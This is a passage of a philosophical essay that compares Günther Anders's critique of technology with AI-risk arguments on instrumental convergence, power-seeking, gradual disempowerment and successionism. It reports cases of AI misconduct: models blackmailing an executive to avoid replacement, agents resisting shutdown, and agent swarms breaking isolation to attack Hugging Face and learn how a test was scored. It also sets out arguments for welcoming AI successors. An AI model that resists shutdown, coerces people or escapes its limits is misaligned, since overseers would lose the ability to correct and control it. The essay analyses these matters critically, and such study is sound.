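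Marx's version is easier to defend because competition supplies a mechanism. Anders gives only part of one. He explains why a machine works better in orderly surroundings, but says much less about who will pay to make the surroundings orderly.

He returned to the theme in *We, Sons of Eichmann*, his 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders argues that a machine exists to perform as well as it can, so it needs surroundings that guarantee its performance, and it draws in whatever it lacks. He writes, in the translation given in Political Theology, that "the whole world today is transforming into a machine". People would then become machine parts, raw materials or waste, or would reduce others to such roles. He did not think that this "millenarian empire" had arrived. The Political Theology essay suggests that the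 AI industry may be realising it, since the industry absorbs electricity, water and data without visible limit.

The AI industry is expanding like the machines Anders describes, but people plan its expansion. Executives decide to build data centres and investors decide to finance them. Anders would not have denied this, because his letter would be pointless if people had no say in what machines do. In it he asks Klaus Eichmann to stop defending his father and to see that everyone now lives in an "Eichmann world", in which conscientious people do their part of something monstrous.

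Devices can also influence people without having goals. *The obsolescence of politics* (Nosthoff and Maschewski, 2019) quotes a 1958 essay in which Anders argues that a society that uses bugging devices, whatever its political system, gets into the habit of regarding people as things that may be exposed, and so risks sliding into totalitarianism. A microphone has no goals, but it gives its owners a new ability, and they come to think that using it is normal. Anders concludes that no device is morally neutral. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the claim that devices have goals.

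### What can be made must be made

In the introduction to volume two, written in 1979, Anders sums up this kind of pressure as "What can be made must be made," which he calls the ruling principle of the present industrial age. In his account, people no longer decide what they need and then work out how to make it. Once something is technically possible, they treat making it as a duty and failing to make it as a kind of abortion. He derives a second rule from this, that everyone must use what can be used.

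His main example is the arms industry, which makes enough weapons to destroy humanity many times over. No one needs this many. Anders explains the excess partly by rivalry between states. When one state threatens another with its weapons, the other improves its own, and the first then has to improve again. He remarks that the United States needed the Soviet Union to justify its build-up, and would have had to invent it if it had not existed.

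Taken literally, the two rules are false. Since 1945 no state has detonated a nuclear weapon in war. Anders avoids this objection by counting a threat as a use, but then a weapon in a bunker is in use as long as the enemy knows about it, and it is hard to imagine what would count as an unused weapon. He says poison gas is no exception because in 1918 it endangered the soldiers who released it. That danger explains why an army might hold back, but by citing it he concedes that armies sometimes do. He was also alarmed by cloning and did not know whether anyone had already cloned a human being. Nearly fifty years later nobody has credibly shown that they have, although cloning works on other mammals, and many countries forbid cloning humans.

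The rules are more accurate as a description of who bears the burden of proof. People who want to build something possible rarely have to justify it, but people who don't want it built do. Opponents of cloning, for example, had to argue their case in public for a long time before it was banned.

Anders attributes the demand for arms to technology in the main text, but in a footnote he blames producers seeking profit. He writes that the lobby for American heavy industry produced false statistics about Soviet weapons to create demand for its own, and that producers present their interest in profit as a national necessity. He seems not to have regarded the two explanations as rivals. The footnote is better evidence against the objection, because a lobby has goals and adapts to resistance. But the goals are the lobby's, and a government could frustrate them by exposing the false figures.

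In his discussion of automation, Anders cites an April 1978 report in *Der Spiegel* that the Japanese firm Kawasaki was boasting of a factory without workers. He insists that not even the most fanatical manager of such a programme aims at unemployment. Managers want to keep their enterprises running, and they put people out of work in the process. This comes close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that can happen without anyone intending it.

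Fuchs does not think this is technological determinism, and the essay in Political Theology agrees. Fuchs points out that Anders wanted philosophers to find the point at which a "yes" to technology turns into scepticism or a plain "no". In the same passage, Anders writes that it would be crazy to cast suspicion on technology in front of a starving Indian whose country tractors could save. So Anders was not a determinist in 1969, but it is much harder to say the same of him in 1960, when he held that the victory of the single machine could no longer fail.

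### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The argument that an AI system might become dangerous without anyone giving it a malicious goal has two parts, which Nick Bostrom gave their standard names in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, one that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have an enormous amount of this skill and use all of it to make paperclips.

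Some philosophers reply that a really intelligent being would recognise what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom can leave that open because he defines intelligence as skill at finding means, and a system with that skill alone could do great damage. But orthogonality only concerns which goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce.

Bostrom also argues for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A system can't make paperclips or cure diseases once it is switched off, so whichever of these it wants, it has a reason to avoid being switched off. He gives similar arguments for acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking and technology, and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much the same case in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), using the example of a robot that only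 wants to play chess well and would therefore resist being unplugged. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

That definition would fit Anders's account almost unchanged. He also reasons from requirements that very different purposes share. His examples of products are bread and hand grenades, and the factories that make either one need power, metal, labour and customers. Like Omohundro, he expects machines to grow without malice and largely regardless of their original purpose.

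But needing something is different from seeking it. A lawnmower needs petrol as much as a robot needs current, and when its tank is empty it does nothing until someone who wants the lawn cut refills it. For Bostrom's argument to work, the system itself has to register what it lacks, predict what would supply it, and act on the prediction. In Anders, a person always does this, though often with little choice. The orthogonality thesis applies even less to Anders's apparatus, which has no final goal that could vary independently of its intelligence.

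### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the convergence argument in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). They used the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves from state to state and each state yields a reward. Later rewards may count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the greatest total reward. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average across many different reward functions. A state therefore has more power when it gives the agent options that are useful for many purposes.

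A small case shows the idea. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to one end state, where the agent remains. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can choose one of three end states. Someone draws a reward for each of the four end states at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution, so that ties don't matter. Ignoring delay, the agent should go wherever the highest reward is. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have it, and three of them lie to the right, so

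P(right path is best) = 3 × 1/4 = 3/4.

The agent is more likely to go right because that path leads to more places where the best reward could be, not because it values choice for its own sake. With 99 end states on the right, the probability that the best reward is there would be 99/100. If the left path stands for being shut down and the right path for staying in operation, most randomly drawn goals favour staying in operation.

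The right path takes one step longer, and ignoring the delay is an assumption that matters. Suppose the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for half. The right path is then best only if the left reward is less than half of the highest of the three rewards on the right. That highest reward averages 3/4, so the probability that the right path is best falls to 3/8. Most goals now favour the left path, so an impatient agent may prefer to be shut down.

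The general theorem does not depend on any particular distribution. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, reshuffle its rewards among the states, and prove that, if the environment has certain symmetries, at least half of the reshuffled versions favour keeping more options open.

This shows less about AI systems than it may seem to. Engineers do not draw rewards at random. If they reliably reward a system most for stopping when someone asks it to, the left path is best every time, however many end states lie to the right. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, while training produces systems that are good at some things and bad at others. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, but the trained system need not pursue reward, and the theorem doesn't address what it pursues, if anything. The model also contains no other people, so power in Turner's sense need not be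 power over anyone. Turner later objected to readers who treated the result as evidence about trained systems.

Others have tried to close the gap. In "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training and then faces a possible shutdown in a new situation. They proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, but only by assuming that its goal is in effect picked at random from all the goals that would have earned the same reward in training. That assumption is disputed, because training might favour goals that include accepting correction, or simple habits that hardly deserve to be called goals, and mathematics alone can't determine which.

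### Agents that exceed their instructions

Experiments provide a little more evidence. In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Also in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models working on simple problems prevented their own shutdown, occasionally even when told to allow it and much more often without that instruction. Since the models had been trained to finish tasks, they may have resisted shutdown only to finish the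 task, which is the same reason a chess robot would resist being unplugged.

By the summer of 2026 such behaviour was also occurring outside the laboratory. OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) describes how the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored, more than to steal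 the answers.

This is instrumental convergence on a modest scale. Knowing how the test was graded would help with almost any task in it, and the agents went well outside the test to find out. But their aim still came from an assignment that people had given them, and nothing METR reported has to be explained by a final goal of seizing power. The motive is also inferred from what the agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

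Other cases vary in how much the agents themselves contributed. "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported breaches of real organisations during evaluations that people had misconfigured, so part of the fault lay in the set-up. "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (The Next Web, September 2026) described simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise suggests that greater ability does not by itself make agents stay within their instructions.

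### An arms industry and an AI agent

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James offered a useful test for telling a goal from a mere tendency. Iron filings move towards a magnet, as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs over it or finds another way round. A system with only a tendency moves in a certain direction under given conditions, while a system with a goal can change its route when the conditions change.

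By this test, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had a goal, at least for a few days. They did their own planning, looking for a way past each barrier they met and sharing what they found.

Everyone in an arms industry plans only part of it. An engineer wants a better missile, a company wants the contract, and a general wants to avoid being weaker than the enemy. Some of these planners are organisations, and an organisation can have views that differ from those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Suppose three directors will build a missile only if it is both affordable and legal. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only affordable, and one thinks it is only legal. Only the first would build it, but if the board votes separately on affordability and legality, each passes two to one, and the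 board builds a missile that most of its members oppose. If List and Pettit are right, Anders was justified in counting a company as more than the people in it, and the critic is wrong to say that Anders's machines want nothing.

An arms race between two countries, by contrast, has no board and no procedure for forming a common view, and neither government wants the race itself. Obstacles still don't necessarily stop it. When voters tire of paying, a lobby can point to a new threat, and when a treaty forbids one kind of missile, engineers can work on another. This makes the race look like Romeo, but some person or organisation makes each detour for its own reasons. Anders's total apparatus is the arms race on a larger scale, so it would be a collection of agents but not itself an agent.

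The difference affects how each could be stopped. Someone can switch off an AI agent or cut off its access, provided that they notice in time and the agent has not already prepared for this. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack had ended, and later paused part of its training for two weeks. Dismissing a general would not end an arms race, because another would take over. Governments can end an arms race by agreement, without it hiding or copying itself elsewhere, though each has reason to fear being the only one to keep the agreement. Anders also wondered, to his own discomfort, whether an economy without full central planning might leave more loopholes for freedom. Such loopholes help people resist an apparatus, but they might equally help an AI agent escape human control.

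The objection is right about search, since Anders never describes a machine that works out what its overseers will do and plans around them. Superhuman AI is a distinct danger because it might do this. A grid or an arms race that has got out of hand is no cleverer at evading people than the people who run it. But the objection is wrong if it means that only something with a goal can escape human control. Managers who only want to keep their factories busy can bring about an outcome that none of them chose. Preventing it requires changing each manager's incentives, because nobody is plotting it.

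The two dangers can exist together. Instrumental convergence may explain what agents do once they are running, but not why companies that have seen such behaviour keep building more capable agents. The idea that "what can be made must be made" at least begins to explain this, provided we add Anders's footnote about the people who profit.

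## Does gradual disempowerment repeat Anders's argument?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the world even if AI improves in small steps and does what its users ask, because governments and companies could find, year by year, that they can manage without people. They published another version, *Position* (2025), in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference. They think the loss would probably be permanent and might end in human extinction. Their survey of earlier philosophy starts with Bostrom and omits Anders, although he had described much of the same process by 1979.

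### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. They call such institutions "aligned", using the word more broadly than engineers do. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But institutions also stay aligned because they need people to do the work. A government that starved its workers, for example, would soon have no revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

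"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee as its economic example. Someone can buy one because she earns wages and because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to be paid. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages have made up about 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. If AI does nearly all thinking work better and more cheaply, people will have no other work to move to, and the money will go to whoever owns the AI. A firm that insists on human supervision will lose business to firms that don't. People will also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which will make AI more necessary.

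In discussing the state, the authors draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers granted rights partly because they needed people's taxes and military service. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and guards itself with automated weapons does not depend on its people for revenue or protection.

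Culture depends on people too, because a belief survives only if people adopt it and pass it on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an ideology could harm people badly and still spread. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found they could easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, calls the argument about culture a great point.

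Each loss can speed up the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, which bring looser rules and more wealth. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer relies on them.

### A country that no longer needs its taxpayers

An invented example shows how this might work. A country has ten million adults, all employed at the start. Its government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 20%. AI then doubles total income but halves wages. The amounts below are in billions of crowns a year.

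| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 300 | 150 |
| Income from capital | 200 | 850 |
| Total income | 500 | 1,000 |
| Tax on wages | 90 | 45 |
| Tax on capital | 40 | 170 |
| Total revenue | 130 | 215 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 21% |

Suppose the government does something so unpopular that half the workers stay at home for a year. Before AI, half the machinery stands idle as well, so the government loses half its revenue, or 65 billion. After AI, it loses half the tax on wages (22.5 billion), but income from capital falls by only 5%, which reduces revenue by another 8.5 billion. The government still collects 184 billion, more than the 130 billion it collected before AI when everyone worked, so it can wait for the workers to return instead of negotiating with them.

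The government's spending changes too. Suppose better schools would raise wages by 8%, and new power stations costing the same would raise income from capital by 4%. Before AI, the schools would add 7.2 billion a year to tax revenue and the power stations 1.6 billion. Afterwards, the schools would add 3.6 billion and the power stations 6.8 billion. A finance minister who looks only at revenue will switch from schools to power stations without wishing anyone harm.

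The same shift affects politics. If workers pay 1% of their wages to unions and owners spend 1% of their income on lobbying, the unions have 3 billion to the owners' 2 billion before the shift, and 1.5 billion to the owners' 8.5 billion after it. The government could still compensate the workers. Their average take-home pay has fallen from 21,000 crowns to 10,500, but the treasury has 85 billion more, enough to give every adult 8,500. People would then live almost as well as they used to, but they would risk losing much of their income if they angered the government.

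I chose these numbers to make the mechanism visible, and one of them does most of the work.

The 5% figure holds only if companies can easily replace the strikers. If half of all income from capital still depended on them, the strike would cost the government 107.5 billion, again half its revenue, even though wages are only a small part of the economy. A few thousand irreplaceable electricians might have more power than millions of people in other jobs.

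The closest real cases are countries that depend on oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence that governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross, in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in "The Big Oil Change" (2014) that the harm to democracy appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries and begun to keep the profits.

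If Andersen and Ross are right, the oil states support the argument, but they also suggest that it matters who receives the money. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if a government could replace those people too.

### Critics of the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most detailed criticism. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse, and treat people as onlookers. In his view, people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812; the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s; and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023,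 partly over AI. He expects a conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has displaced, and notes that many of the displaced will be skilled professionals, who may organise more easily. He also thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely because the United States, the European Union and China will take different paths.

He is only partly right that they ignore resistance. They discuss protest and why it might fail. AI surveillance could help a government stop unrest before it spreads, and a country that held back from AI could fall behind its rivals. They also list things people could do, including taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions. But they say little about the years when companies still need most of their workers, who would then have the most bargaining power.

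Jedlička's older examples show that people resist, but not that they win. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Other readers accepted the problem but disagreed about remedies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper but thought all the known solutions looked horrible. In a discussion of his review on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that current technical plans for alignment are necessary but not sufficient. Another disagreed and appealed to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. On this view, if AI systems reliably accept correction, people can always tell them to stop and hand the work back.

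That helps only if the people losing influence are the ones giving the instructions. A company can tell a perfectly obedient system to replace its staff, and the staff have no authority to correct it. The managers have that authority, but a competitor may ruin them if they use it.

On the same forum, a commenter on the post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and more evidence, and doubted that "systemic" work was the best response. The request is fair, because the paper explains well why each institution might drift but doesn't estimate how quickly, or how much human labour must remain for workers to keep their leverage.

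### What Anders had already described

Anders also starts from the idea that nobody needs to intend the outcome, not even his factory managers. In his 1979 introduction, he proposed a "workers quotient", the number of workers needed to supply a hundred workers with everything they use, including products that meet needs industry has created. He claimed that in the industrial countries this number was falling steadily towards zero, and that work would become a privilege for a shrinking elite. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine labour's share of income falling towards zero.

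He also thought this wave of automation differed from earlier ones. Nineteenth-century weavers and farm workers had eventually found places in industry, he wrote, but this time there would be "no refuge". He was wrong about the timing, since most working-age adults in rich countries still had jobs decades later. He gave no good reason why people should run out of work to do when the machines of 1979 could set type but not write articles. Kulveit and colleagues do give a reason, which is that AI may compete with people in almost every kind of thinking.

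Anders is better on what work becomes for those who keep it. In an automated factory, he says, the worker becomes a watchman who sits and waits for a signal, half hoping for a breakdown so that he can do something. The worker has a job but makes nothing himself, and Anders compares him with unemployed Germans whom the authorities set to digging holes during the Depression, and who knew that the next shift would fill them in. Anders admits that factory pay was higher than ever and that the work no longer wore people out, but he complains that industry has "defrauded" workers of making things.

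The two accounts differ on whether the economy needs human consumers. In Anders's account, people must keep buying so that factories can keep producing. He retells a story from *The Thousand and One Nights* in which a condemned man will be spared if he can eat a hundred loaves, which he can't. Anders says people today bake the loaves themselves, and their weakness is that they cannot need as much as they produce. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that no longer makes goods for people. Companies could buy mainly from one another, building computing centres for purposes that have nothing to do with people. Consumers would then lose the function that Anders's humiliated consumer still had.

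Anders called people who are carried along beside technology "co-historical". The term would suit citizens who still vote while AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians. Nosthoff and Maschewski develop this political side of Anders's thought in their essay on the obsolescence of politics. They criticise proposals such as "algorithmic regulation" and the "smart state", in which officials would measure behaviour continuously and adjust the rules automatically, leaving little to debate. They borrow Anders's term "integral power" for control that works because people fit in willingly. Anders wrote that the ideal subject of surveillance happily helps to give up his own privacy.

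People who refuse to use new technology may be put at a disadvantage. Nosthoff and Maschewski quote a prediction by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen, both then at Google, that governments might register people with no online profiles as suspicious and search them more thoroughly at airports. Kulveit and colleagues expect less overt pressure. They think living without AI will become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer.

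Nosthoff and Maschewski most fear the loss of *Unfestgelegtheit*, Anders's word for the fact that nature has not fixed humans to one way of life, so they can arrange their world differently. This fear resembles the claim that disempowerment could become irreversible. But "loss" is too strong a word for the present, since the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, changed what companies may do with personal information, although it did not stop them collecting it.

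Anders also tried to explain why people who resent machines don't rebel, an explanation Jedlička finds missing from the later paper. In a Japanese arcade he watched a man with an artificial leg play pachinko, a kind of upright pinball, for hours. Anders decided that the man was taking revenge on the arcade machine for what the factory's machines did to him all day. He thought that employers and workers alike treat hostility to machines as unthinkable, so the anger comes out after work, when it doesn't harm production. Anders was guessing about a stranger, who may have had other reasons to play.

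Anders didn't always expect the anger to stay harmless. In a fable about Molussia, an invented country he often used, unemployed workers occupy automated factories and demand to work. The managers have them killed, the occupations continue, and the society collapses. This outcome is closer to the conflict Jedlička expects than to the smooth decline in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Powerless while still needed

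The deepest disagreement is about the past. Kulveit and colleagues think that people have had influence because institutions needed them, and that AI will end this. Anders thought that people had already lost control by the 1950s, when factories were still full of workers. If he was right, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

One of the paper's own images supports Anders. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a fully automated economy with cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they can't understand or influence. But the farm's owner feeds the cattle because he depends on them completely, and they still have no power. Slavery is a worse example from human history. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved people to grow their crops, so they used violence to force them to work.

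So being needed isn't enough unless people can act together to withhold what others need from them, without suffering more than they can bear. Anders doubted that modern workers could do this. According to Dawsey, he rejected the Marxist idea that factories teach workers solidarity, and called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist". He described what happens to people there with the Nazi term *Gleichschaltung*, which meant forcing institutions into line.

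The history of organised labour counts heavily against this. On 30 December 1936, workers at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, stopped work and stayed inside the factories. They held only a few plants, but these made parts that the others needed, and most of the company's production stopped. The governor sent the National Guard but did not order it to remove the strikers. After 44 days the company recognised their union. Anders was right that modern industry joins many factories into something like one machine, but in Flint this gave a small number of workers more power.

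Timothy Mitchell makes a similar argument about fuel in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). Coal needed many miners and travelled along a few railway lines, so miners and railway workers could cut off a country's energy. They used this power to win political rights and welfare. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could reroute it more easily, which weakened labour. When British miners struck in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and power stations burned more oil. The miners went back after a year without an agreement. They lost leverage when others could do without them, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well but Anders's badly, because if people were already powerless, the miners would have had no leverage to lose.

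The unions' gains also show where Anders had a point. In the winter of 1945–46, the car workers' union demanded that General Motors raise wages without raising the price of cars, and open its books to show that it could. The company refused to give the union a say in such decisions. In 1950 the two sides signed a five-year contract, which journalists called the Treaty of Detroit, with pensions and regular pay rises. The workers got a much better share of the proceeds, but the company kept control of what it made and how.

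Lucas Aerospace was a British company that depended heavily on military orders. In 1976, facing job losses, its union representatives published a plan for about 150 other products, including medical equipment and heat pumps. Management rejected it. The workers could imagine a different use for their machines, which Anders's picture of the workplace makes hard to explain, but they lacked the authority to carry out their plan.

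Workers have sometimes won a say over technology. West German printers struck in 1978 over computer typesetting, when Anders was writing that fear was spreading through their industry. They won an agreement that gave trained printers priority for work at the new terminals for some years, though their craft disappeared anyway. The American screenwriters' agreement of 2023 bars studios from treating AI text as a writer's work or making writers use AI. Both groups succeeded while employers still needed them, and the printers' case suggests that such a victory can delay the loss of a craft without preventing it.

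Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as giving people what they want, and by that standard the pay and pensions of the postwar decades are strong evidence for their view. Anders asked who decides what gets made, so he could accept that pay rose and still object that workers had no say over the hydrogen bomb. If AI removes the need for workers, they lose their bargaining power over pay too, so Anders's pessimism about the past is no reason to worry less about the future.

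### Machines or owners

Dawsey objects that Anders blames mechanisation for harm that capitalism does. Anders leaves out competition, the accumulation of capital and the pursuit of profit, and Dawsey suspects him of a "fetishism of technology", which means treating a relation between people as a power of things. The Lucas case supports Dawsey, since the same machines could have made heat pumps but the owners' representatives refused.

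Anders would answer that his managers behave alike in East and West. The comparison supports each side on a different point. The economic system mattered, since Soviet enterprises typically kept more workers than they needed and machines did not lead to unemployment there as they did in the West. But abolishing private ownership did not by itself give people control, because Soviet workers still could not form independent unions or decide what their factories made.

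The charge of fetishism is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues. In their account, AI spreads because firms and states compete, and those that refuse to use it lose to those that adopt it. They describe companies lobbying against regulation to protect future profits, and they cite earlier work on how corporations pursue shareholder returns at the expense of human welfare. Marx would have recognised the mechanism. Jedlička calls the argument technologically deterministic, but competition is a relation between people, who can change its rules.

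Dawsey's other complaint, that Anders turns a conflict between classes into a problem for humanity as a whole, applies more directly to Kulveit and colleagues. In the invented country, someone receives the 850 billion. As long as people own and control the AI, the owners gain what the workers lose, and "human disempowerment" describes only what happens to the workers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may eventually lose control too. They cite the argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its great wealth, and they suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They may be right, but the owners' power would grow for years first, and people resisting them would need to know who their opponents were.

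Changing the owners might not be enough either. If Andersen and Ross are right about oil, governments became less accountable when they took over the industry, because they then had money that didn't come from taxpayers. A state that owned all the AI would be in the same position.

Citizens could instead own the AI directly, somewhat as every resident of Alaska receives a yearly payment from a fund built on the state's oil revenue. In the invented country, equal shares would pay each adult 68,000 crowns a year after tax, more than three times the old average take-home wage. Citizens would no longer be poor, and as shareholders they could dismiss the managers. But they would keep their shares only as long as the government and its security forces respected their ownership, and they could no longer defend it by threatening to strike.

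## What would Anders answer to those who welcome machine successors?

Anders, Dawsey, and Kulveit and colleagues all assume that losing control of the future would be bad for people and therefore bad. A small group of writers disagrees and thinks it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. This view is known as successionism, and its supporters hold it for different reasons. Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton think machines will inherit the world anyway and that we can regard them as our children. Daniel Faggella thinks only certain machines would deserve to inherit it. Derek Shiller argues that we ought to make way for machines because their lives could be better than ours.

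Anders died in 1992, before most of the arguments for welcoming machine successors were written, so any answer attributed to him is a reconstruction from his writings on shame, nihilism and human nature.

### Machines as our offspring

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that people inherit not only genes but also a growing body of culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people to maintain it, he argues, but machines do more of this work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He welcomes a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

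He also has a reason that concerns individuals. When people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives, but much of what they have learned is lost. A mind in a machine could avoid this loss. In his next book, *Robot*, he expected many people to upload themselves into computers and wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values", according to the publisher's text on AbeBooks.

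A human child resembles its parents without anyone planning it, because it has the same kind of body and most of the same emotions. A machine will share our goals only if engineers manage to give them to it. This is the alignment problem, and Moravec writes as if engineers will solve it. If the machines kept our engineering but dropped our friendships, music and jokes, it would be odd to say they had inherited our culture.

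Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession by AI, or by people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
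2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton uses the first step to explain why nobody will prevent the second and third. That step is less secure than he thinks, because governments that agree on little else have sometimes agreed not to pursue a technology, as many did with human cloning. The fourth step is plausible if the gap in intelligence is very large, though the most intelligent people seldom rule.

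Sutton then encourages people to feel good about the outcome. He divides the history of the universe into the stages of dust, stars, life and designed things. He calls plants, animals and people "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but he expects us to understand the minds we design. He thinks we can choose whether to call these minds our offspring and be proud of them or to be horrified. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

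Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. If we knew that the next human generation would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing power to them, even though they would be our biological offspring. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls atom bombs or states. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the whole future should go, and more appropriate for people to work towards their own local goals. But he agreed that any change should be voluntary.

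Sutton's two positions are hard to combine. Succession isn't inevitable if people can refuse it, and if it is inevitable because nobody can coordinate a refusal, it will happen to many people who never agreed to it.

Anders would also have disliked the advice about local goals, since he thought people who each do their own job conscientiously can together kill everyone. He wrote of the bomb, "What has the power to affect everyone is everyone's concern," a line Robert Bellafiore quotes in a 2026 essay for the magazine Compact. I think this is true of AI too, and it doesn't depend on any theory of shame. Most people have no say over atom bombs, but that is a fault in how the world is run and a poor reason to give them no say over their successors.

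Sutton also makes a moral argument that does not depend on succession being inevitable. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he holds that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. He may be right, if the systems can suffer or have interests. But that would be a reason to treat them decently or not to build them, and decent treatment does not require letting them replace humanity.

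### A worthy successor

Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts a podcast called *The Trajectory*, is more selective. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His interview series, which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, is about which intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His two main criteria are consciousness and the capacity to keep developing new powers and forms. In a conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), he also discussed kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella, too, would consider it a catastrophe if an unconscious system wiped us out and then made paperclips.

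Some of his guests set similar conditions. The astronomer Martin Rees's position is clear from the title of his episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, gives a milder version in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, in which the successor is a whole civilisation made wiser with the help of AI. That civilisation could include people, and many who reject successionism would welcome it.

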